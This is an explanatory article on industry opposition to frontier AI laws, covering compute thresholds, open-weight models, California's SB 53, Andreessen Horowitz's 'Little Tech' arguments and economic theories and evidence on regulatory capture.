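# Industry opposition to frontier AI oversight: venture investors, open-source advocates and the regulatory capture argument

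## What is frontier AI oversight, and who opposes it?

Frontier AI oversight means the legal or official duties that governments place on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These duties range from publishing a safety plan to getting official permission before releasing a model. Supporters want them in order to prevent very large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, or escaping its developer's control. Since 2023, venture investors, startups, open-source organisations, some large technology companies and a number of well-known academics have campaigned against many of these duties, mainly in California and Washington, D.C. Their arguments overlap more than their interests do, and an argument against one duty often doesn't apply to another.

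### Which models count as frontier models

Developers need to know before training begins whether a law will apply to a model, so a statute cannot just refer to "the most capable models". Lawmakers have mostly turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with rules taking effect above a set amount called a compute threshold. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip once standard in AI data centres, can complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion a second. The best-known American threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take about 10,000 of those chips a year at full speed. In practice it would take two or three times as many, because chips in large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of their top speed, according to *Estimation*, a methods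 guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models.

Anyone without the chip records can count from the model instead. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter costs about two operations per token on the way forward through the model. The correction step that follows costs about four more, which makes six. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

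compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens once takes about 10^26 operations. The developer knows its own total far better than outsiders, who often have to guess at these inputs. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is based on second-hand reports, and Epoch gives estimates of that kind a margin of roughly thirtyfold in either direction.

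The number of operations used to train a model is an odd legal trigger, but it has practical advantages. As Heim and Koessler argue, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts poorly funded developers. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which makes them more dangerous in the wrong hands. But compute is an imprecise measure of danger. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and developers have other ways to get more ability from less compute. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives the example of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and gains more ability than its own compute total would suggest. Heim and Koessler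 conclude that officials should use a threshold only as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and then use closer tests to settle what the developer has to do.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set 10^26 training operations as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses 10^26 and adds a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

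Lawmakers and researchers disagree about which computing power counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a model, usually added about 1 percent when they wrote in 2024. Developers have since put far more computing power into those later stages, and California counts them. On a plain reading of the statute, though, a startup that adapts someone else's large model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the startup itself has used or intends to use.

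A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. Many of those models will no longer be near the frontier. Unless legislators raise the threshold, small companies' protection will depend mainly on the revenue test, which legislators can also change. The bill's findings include a warning that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

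### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), run them privately and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

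People often call such models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, disputes this. It says open-source AI must let people use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Weights alone do not make that possible, because they leave out the training code and a proper account of the data. Developers may withhold some files, so a hospital could keep patient records private if it described them in detail. But they must provide enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Ayah Bdeir, Mozilla's AI strategy lead, thinks this goes well beyond what most AI companies offer, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

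Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers who tested the definition approved OLMo, from the research institute AI2, Pythia, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, and a few others, but rejected Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok. So when a politician or lobbyist defends "open source" against a law on frontier AI, the models at stake are mostly open-weight ones from well-funded companies.

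Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier for the question to matter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the same summer, describes "narrowing performance gaps". Epoch's measurement does not support that claim for the best models, though four months is a short lead.

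### Five duties, from light to heavy

"Regulation" can mean very different things in this dispute. The table ranks the main duties by how much they usually burden a developer.

| Duty | What the developer has to do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Explain how it tests for and limits severe risks, and keep to the plan | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| Report incidents | Tell an official body about serious failures by a deadline | Monitoring and legal review, mostly when something goes wrong |
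| Outside audit | Open its records, and perhaps its models, to an independent examiner | Fees, preparation and access to confidential material |
| Duty of care with liability | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, or answer for it in court | Hard to predict: damages, insurance, caution about what to release |
| Permission before release | Wait for a government to approve the model | Delay for every model, and sometimes refusal |

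This order is approximate, because a demanding audit could cost more than a loosely worded duty of care, and a lenient licence might cost less than either.

SB 53 stays on the two lowest steps. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), legislators responded to opposition by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that the law also does not make developers liable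 for what others do with their models. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did include a duty of care.

Each objection should therefore be judged against the specific duty it targets. A company that gives away its model weights has an obvious reason to fear liability for what strangers do with them, but no comparable reason to fear publishing a safety plan. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained on a Lawfare podcast that assessing harmful uses far downstream takes "more sizable teams" than a startup has. That is a serious objection to a duty that covers startups, but a much weaker one to a duty that begins at $500 million in revenue.

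Perault's firm, usually called a16z, draws such distinctions. Its *Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine pillars, including punishing harmful uses, protecting against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, and setting a national standard for AI model transparency. So a16z, the most prominent opponent of frontier laws, accepts some disclosure, as long as the standard is national.

That condition brings in preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* asks the federal government to take over lawmaking on the design, construction and performance of AI models, arguing that a patchwork of state laws burdens large platforms but could cripple startups. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* adds a constitutional concern, that one large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country. Who makes a rule and how strict it is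 are separate questions, but in practice they are linked. If Congress preempts state laws, developers face one federal standard instead of as many as fifty state ones, or no rules at all if Congress doesn't pass a standard of its own.

### Who the opponents are

Andreessen Horowitz has been the most vocal opponent, and it has influence in the government. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cites current and former aides who say the firm is regularly the first outsider that top White House officials call when considering moves on AI. A venture firm raises money from pension funds, endowments and rich individuals, buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them years later for far more. It usually keeps a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the fund and about a fifth of the profits. Most of the companies disappoint, so the profit comes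 from the few that grow enormous. Anything that slows their growth or makes them harder to sell costs the investors money.

In July 2024 the founders of a16z set out their politics in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They use "Little Tech" for startups, as opposed to the incumbents of Big Tech, and promise to back or oppose politicians of either party on that issue alone. They also complain that regulators stop big companies from buying startups. On this point the interests of investors can conflict with those of competition, since a sale to an incumbent is one of the main ways a venture firm gets paid. The firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, large companies that train frontier models. Y Combinator, the other venture firm prominent in the fight, invests at an earlier stage. It puts a modest sum into each of several hundred new companies a year for a stake of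 about 7 percent, so it depends on a steady supply of founders who can start cheaply.

Very few startups train models using anywhere near 10^26 operations. Most build products on models that other companies have trained, and they need cheap, reliable access to those models. A frontier law would affect them indirectly if it delayed a model, raised its price or led a developer to keep the weights private. A small number of well-funded startups do train large models and would face the law's duties directly.

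Open-source organisations have a different interest, the freedom to publish and to build on what others publish. The Open Source Initiative and the Mozilla Foundation, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, are non-profits. Hugging Face is a company, but much of the open-model community shares its work on the company's website, many of them without earning anything from it. Duane O'Brien, the Initiative's executive director, argues that every AI system in the headlines exists because researchers shared their work openly (O'Brien, in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*). The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports calls for more American open models, for the sake of competition, local control and lower costs. This is an argument for public support as much as against rules, and the Initiative treats government regulation of AI as a separate issue from its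 definition of open source.

Meta and Nvidia are an odd fit for a campaign on behalf of small companies, because both are very large. Meta earns its money from advertising, and releasing its Llama models could draw outside developers to its technology and weaken rivals that sell access to closed models. Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train and run their models, so it gains from every additional buyer, whether that buyer's models are open or closed.

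Three academics gave the campaign much of its scientific standing by speaking out against SB 1047 in 2024. Andrew Ng teaches at Stanford, co-founded Google's deep-learning team and runs a fund that starts AI companies. Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford built ImageNet, the image collection that helped set off modern AI, and co-founded World Labs, a startup whose investors include a16z. These commercial ties do not make their arguments wrong. All three also had a scholarly reason for concern, since university researchers depend on open models because they cannot afford to train comparable ones.

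### The four claims

The same four claims turn up across these groups, with different weight in each:

- Rules entrench incumbents, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would sink a new one, and so, as Andreessen and Horowitz put it, can "pull the rope ladder up behind them".
- The law should govern harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone, the position of Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*.
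- Rules burden open release, because they hold developers responsible for copies that they can neither watch nor withdraw.
- Rules help China, because they slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on.

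## What is regulatory capture, and how could it happen in AI?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of all or part of that industry. When Andreessen and Horowitz accuse big companies of seeking rules that keep out competitors, they draw on half a century of economics about why a business might want rules. The same literature also covers industries that benefit themselves by weakening or preventing rules, and supporters of AI oversight can accuse its opponents of doing this.

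### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971, many economists assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly works to their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but people have linked the idea with his article ever since.

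Stigler started from the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can ask the government to use that power in four ways: to pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (as butter producers would like to do with margarine), or fix prices. He thought that control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they could have kept it to themselves, but he argued that they preferred the quota because new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of the cash.

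Small groups can win such favours in a democracy because most voters lose little from any one of them and have no reason to study it. The companies that gain have a strong reason to organise, and they can offer a political party votes and money. A legislator who turns these industries down makes determined enemies, and the public seldom notices.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long enough for trucks to pose little threat, and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to explain when states began to license 11 occupations, but admitted that the results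 were "not robust". An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among his article's five main weaknesses.

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Stigler's argument to AI. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because a badly designed technology law concentrates its benefits on incumbents and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else. But some of the costs of a frontier AI law would fall on Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Nvidia, which are rich and well organised, and not only on an inattentive public. Stigler thought that organised opponents could delay or stop an industry's plans. Veterinarians, for instance, got licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to resist higher fees.

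He also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quota, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. California's SB 53 spares smaller developers most of its duties, so it looks more like that quota than like a rule that keeps small competitors out.

Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman developed the theory further in 1976, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. In his model a regulator wants as much political support as possible. Producers give more support when their profits rise, and consumers give less when prices rise. The regulator therefore lets the price rise until the two effects balance:

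support gained per extra dollar of profit × extra profit from a slightly higher price = support lost through that higher price

In Peltzman's model, the regulator sets a price between the competitive level and the one a monopolist would choose, so neither producers nor consumers get everything they want. At the competitive price, a small increase pleases producers a lot and annoys consumers only a little, so the regulator goes higher. At the monopoly price, a further small increase adds nothing to profit but still annoys consumers, so the regulator stops below it. If Peltzman was right, most AI laws will contain something that a large developer likes, and such a clause is weak evidence of who controlled the outcome.

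Peltzman later pointed out that some safety rules do some good but also harm competition. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples include the US Food and Drug Administration's testing requirements for new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Large companies can afford to comply with both more easily than small ones can. The burden on small companies may therefore be a side effect of a safety rule rather than the reason anyone wanted it.

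### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its competitors' costs, even if they all stay in business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, contrasts this strategy with a price war, which loses money now in the hope of higher profits later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately because rivals then produce less, and the company can charge more or sell more. A compulsory product standard, for example, might shut out competitors at almost no cost to a company that already meets it.

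Their model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small competitors. Suppose a rule adds an amount R to what it costs the fringe to produce one more unit, and an amount D to the dominant firm's average cost per unit. The dominant firm is sure to gain if

D < R ÷ (1 + e ÷ (s × (1 − m)))

Here m is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and s is the percentage by which the fringe expands its output in response to the same price rise. The right-hand side is how much the market price would rise if the dominant firm kept its output the same. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, e is 1 and s is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the fringe's cost per unit then raises the price by $4. The dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than $4.

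The formula helps sort AI rules by how well they would serve this purpose. If a rule exempts the fringe, R is zero and the dominant firm can only lose from it. A law with a high revenue threshold therefore cannot raise the costs of startups below the threshold, though it could still favour some companies above it over others. The dominant firm would also gain little from raising its rivals' costs if customers would readily do without the product when its price rose.

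Many AI duties don't fit the formula neatly, because their cost hardly depends on how many customers a developer has. Writing a safety plan costs roughly the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. Such a fixed cost doesn't make serving one more customer more expensive, so it doesn't push up the price in the way the formula describes. Salop and Scheffman note, however, that higher average costs can drive some small firms out and keep others from entering. For most safety duties, then, the question is whether the cost is big enough to change a newcomer's decision to enter.

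Open-weight developers are more exposed. If a law required every developer to be able to shut down all copies of a model, a closed developer could comply easily, but one that had published its weights could not comply at all. Such a law would resemble Salop and Scheffman's product standard, and a closed developer would benefit from it whether or not it had asked for it. Salop and Scheffman showed when a company would benefit from such a rule and so have a motive to seek it, but it would take separate evidence to show that any AI company has acted on that motive.

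### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can't easily ask voters for a law whose purpose is to hurt its competitors, so it helps to have allies who want the law for a better reason. Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had joined another government body in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

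Yandle named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competition for a day. Yandle thought regulators like these laws too, because they are easy to administer. He found the same pattern in the thirteenth century, when London's weavers secured a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London dimensions. A statute that made the largest AI companies' existing safety procedures compulsory for everyone would resemble the weavers' clause.

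Marc Andreessen brought the theory into the AI debate in June 2023 with his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used "Baptists" for people who spread moral panic about AI and "bootleggers" for those who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said the Baptists sincerely believe that new restrictions will prevent a disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government let only a few approved companies sell AI. He also counted as probable bootleggers the academics and activists whose salaries or grants depend on fear of AI. He argued that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

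Andreessen went further on an a16z podcast the following month, saying that big companies want a "government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). He said a newcomer to the AI business would need "fleets of lawyers", former officials on the payroll and long compliance checklists. He cited Dodd-Frank as a precedent. In his view, lawyers and lobbyists did much to write that law, and it left the biggest banks as powerful as before. He thought the AI case was worse because the companies were also seeking protection against open-source models. Several technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had called for regulation around the time they testified to Congress that May, which Andreessen found suspicious.

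This account of a motive is plausible but includes little evidence. A spokesperson for a16z declined to tell Confino which big companies Andreessen meant, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, itself a big company. The biggest banks stayed dominant after Dodd-Frank, but that doesn't show that they wanted the law or that it kept them dominant.

The analogy is also weak because Yandle's bootleggers already operate outside the law, so the Sunday closing rule does not restrict them, while a large AI company would have to obey the rule it had lobbied for. The company would gain only if the rule hurt its competitors more, which is again Salop and Scheffman's condition. The theory also does not address whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol may do great harm regardless of who profits from restricting it, and the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon does not depend on Sam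 Altman's reasons for mentioning it.

The theory also applies to people who want less regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper by an economist who had served under several administrations, argued that such alliances are universal and applied Yandle's theory to deregulation. The campaign against AI oversight could be one such alliance. Open-source volunteers and university researchers make a principled case for freedom to publish, and investors with large stakes in AI companies benefit from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

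### How to test a claim of capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss write that accusations of capture have spread much faster than evidence for them. They compare the usual reasoning behind these accusations to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father days before the father's death, the police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence alone.

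Their definition, which a reviewer quotes in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through "the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has three things to establish:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove it wrong
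- that the policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry meant to bring about the move and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The first step, identifying the public interest, is the hardest in AI policy. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed and ask whether an agency has drifted from them. That works for an agency with a statute to apply, but it doesn't help much when people are fighting over whether to pass a statute at all. Anyone alleging capture then needs an independent estimate of the danger from frontier models, which is what the two sides disagree about.

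Researchers have often gone wrong on the second and third steps by treating an advantage for large companies as proof. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers blamed the quiet influence of existing broadcasters, who stood to gain from less competition. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker went through the records and found essentially no evidence of such influence. In the same book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter add that every major group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had backed the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception quality.

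The regulation of cotton dust in workplaces is a closer parallel to AI. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the dust standard once they complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public likes it. Similarly, an AI company may support a law that matches what it already does because it wants to burden its rivals, because it has little left to lose from the law, or because it fears something stricter.

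Regulators' lack of knowledge can also produce results that look like capture. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, showed that officials in a very technical field may have to rely on companies for information, and may then favour the industry even while pursuing the public interest. In some cases the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. AI is an obvious candidate for this problem because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

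Even proven capture doesn't always justify repeal. Moss and Carpenter consider a captured regulation still worth having if its benefits, minus its costs and the damage done by capture, stay above a cutoff that depends on the alternatives. If a safety law brought $100 million in benefits at a cost of $60 million, and the cutoff were zero, capture could do up to $40 million in damage before the public would be better off without the law. They call capture weak below that point and strong above it, and suspect that strong capture is rare. For frontier AI, the benefits of a safety law are very hard to estimate because they depend on the small probability of an enormous harm. The more likely people think that harm is, the more favouritism they will accept in a law that reduces it, and those who consider it science fiction will accept none.

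### Corrosive capture

Moss and Carpenter use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry uses its influence to weaken, remove or prevent regulation. They judge that in the United States this is now probably much more common than the opposite, where an industry uses regulation to keep out competitors. Most health, safety and environmental rules apply across many industries, so a single industry has less chance of using them against competitors and more reason to reduce its compliance costs.

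Some scholars would rather not call this capture. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic study of law, argued in the same book that companies that fight regulation have not captured anything, and that the term has lost its meaning. Moss and Carpenter keep the term and define it more broadly. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects the AI debate. Under the narrow definition, only supporters of oversight can be guilty of capture, while the broad one could also cover a successful campaign to defeat or dilute an AI law.

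A charge of corrosive capture would have to pass the same test, however. When California legislators removed the independent audits from SB 53, they made the law lighter, and pressure from opponents clearly contributed. To call that corrosive capture, one would also have to show that the audits would have done more good than harm. If the opponents were right that the audits would have been costly and of little use, the legislators were following good advice when they removed them.

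Companies can also influence what officials believe. James Kwak, another contributor, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators adopt an industry's worldview so fully that they think serving the industry serves the public. Luigi Zingales adds that companies can influence regulators through the professions that advise them, as when academics depend on an industry for money or data. Both kinds of influence are very hard to prove because neither requires a bribe or even a request.

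Some critics think AI companies use safety itself in this way. According to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. This is close to the reverse of Andreessen's charge that companies play up the danger to get laws passed. Yew and Judge say companies advertise their safety work to avoid laws. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. Checking whether a company asked for a binding duty or a voluntary one helps to tell the two strategies apart.

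### What researchers have found in AI policy

For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture of American policy on general-purpose AI would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about outcomes like weak regulation or none at all, and about rules that emphasize some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned that large companies would obtain strict rules to shut out startups.

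Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed brought up agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues officials take up and how they discuss them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, where industry money or resources shape research, and nine mentioned information management. AI companies' status among officials and influence over the media were mentioned by seven each. These counts show what a small group of specialists had noticed or feared. They don't measure how often each method is used successfully, and a different 17 experts might have given different answers.

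Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, searched public records for evidence of one of these methods, information capture, in which a company that knows more than its regulator swamps it with technical material. Companies could in principle do this through public comments, because US federal agencies must invite written comments on most proposed rules and often ask for them before drafting anything. The researchers found 40 federal requests for comment that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short submissions, mass-mailed letters and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand, and then compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

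Businesses supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation. The table shows how many sources each group cited for each source a business cited in a comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | no clear difference |
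| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do this more, as food companies have done in public health consultations. 38 commenters, 5 percent of the total, produced 55 percent of the self-citations. These were organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups. However, 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

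This is good evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with research through the public comment process. It is weaker evidence against other forms of capture. Trade associations cite more law than the companies they represent, so companies may leave the formal argument to them. Citations are also a rough measure of information, since an engineer's account of how a model works may be useful without citing anything. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press, where Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage. The nine experts who told Wei's team about information management may well have been thinking of those channels.

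The study also could not show whether the comments changed anything, because many of the 40 requests never led to a rule. Research on other fields is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. None of this research covers state laws such as SB 53, because legislators write them under different procedures.

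### What would count as evidence about an AI law

Together, these theories and tests suggest how to assess a claim that large developers have captured an AI law to keep out competitors.

| What to examine | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Startups or open-weight developers bear heavy duties that cost the largest companies little | Small developers are exempt, and the largest companies bear most of the cost |
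| Where the clause came from | A large developer proposed it or privately pressed for it, and legislators then adopted it | Independent experts proposed it, or large developers lobbied against it |
| What else was possible | Legislators rejected a version that was just as safe and easier on newcomers | Every easier version would have given up real protection |
| What happened afterwards | Fewer companies entered than in similar markets without the law | Newcomers kept entering and raising money at the same rate |

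No single row is enough to establish capture. A costly duty may be an honest mistake if there is no sign of lobbying, and lobbying that changes nothing is a failed attempt at capture. The second row is probably the most informative and the hardest to fill in, because companies' private requests to legislators rarely become public. Public statements are a poor substitute, since a chief executive can endorse "regulation" in a speech while the company's lobbyists work against the actual bill.

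Successive drafts of the bill are the most useful records for supporting a claim of corrosive capture. They should show that a protection was present before an industry campaign and gone afterward, and letters, meetings or donations should link the campaign to the removal. Independent evidence that the protection was worth its cost would make the claim much stronger. The claim would fail if legislators removed the protection because auditors said they could not carry it out, or because a cheaper duty would do the same job, even if investors had lobbied heavily for the change.

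## Do rules on AI developers cost small firms more than large ones?

Most compliance work costs about the same whatever the company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Andreessen Horowitz bases much of its case against frontier laws on this point, which is sound as a general observation about regulation. How strongly it counts against a particular law depends on how much the law makes a developer spend compared with how much the developer must already have spent to be covered. Under the California and New York laws, the required spending looks small by that comparison, but the indirect costs are harder to dismiss.

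### The Little Tech argument

*The Little Tech Agenda*, a political manifesto that Andreessen and Horowitz published on July 5, 2024, does not estimate what any rule costs. AI is one of several grievances, which also include federal action against blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop startups, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that startups keep the American economy and military ahead, and they blame regulatory capture for weak productivity growth since the 1970s and for the soaring price of housing, health care and education. They don't try to separate the effect of regulatory capture from the many other possible causes of such a long slowdown.

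After joining a16z, Matt Perault turned the manifesto into an argument about costs. He had spent more than eight years at Meta, where the policy team grew from a few dozen people at most to several hundred. On the podcast *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), he said that some companies in a16z's portfolio have no general counsel and no policy staff, or a policy team of one. Perault (2025) wrote in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that large companies can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on a complicated law, but startups can't. He also said on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025) that a small company has to take a larger fraction of its engineers and salespeople away from the product.

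Audits are Perault's best example. While at Facebook, he worked on the company's assessment for the Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights standards in the technology industry. Besides paying the auditor, the company needed someone to set up the meetings, find the documents and explain the procedures. Perault guesses that at most companies this takes up a sizable part of at least one person's job. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him, pointed out that few outsiders have the expertise to audit an AI lab, so a developer may also have to wait for an auditor.

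An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a law costs every developer $1 million a year, whatever its size. Then

share of budget = cost of the duty ÷ development budget

A rule that costs every developer $1 million takes 5 percent of a startup's $20 million development budget and 0.01 percent of a large company's $10 billion budget. The startup's burden is 500 times as heavy in proportion. Real duties are rarely this uniform, because a company that releases ten models has more to test and document than a company that releases one. Costs that grow with a developer's activity take about the same share of large and small budgets, so only the fixed costs put small firms at a disadvantage.

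If the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing and the large company still pays $1 million, so the law slightly favours the startup.

### Where to draw the line

Perault accepts exemptions in principle but thinks legislators usually choose the wrong measure. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argued that thresholds based on computing power or training cost cover startups, because a small AI company has to spend heavily before it sells anything. By their estimate, as much as 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. A company with few staff and large investments could therefore exceed a $100 million threshold.

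They also doubt that anyone can say what a model cost. One example is a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's own larger model. The last training run probably cost less than $1,000, but the figure is closer to $1 billion if it includes all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek. A law with a cost threshold would have to specify which figure counts, and a startup would need accounts from both companies to work out the larger one.

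This is a good objection to cost thresholds, and California's legislators eventually adopted a revenue test, though they also kept a compute threshold. They set the revenue threshold far below the two examples Appenzeller and Perault found promising, a $550 billion cutoff in a congressional competition bill and a $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. In 2025, a $100 billion revenue threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is Little Tech in any ordinary sense. Appenzeller and Perault also criticised a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold, which would have covered many startups.

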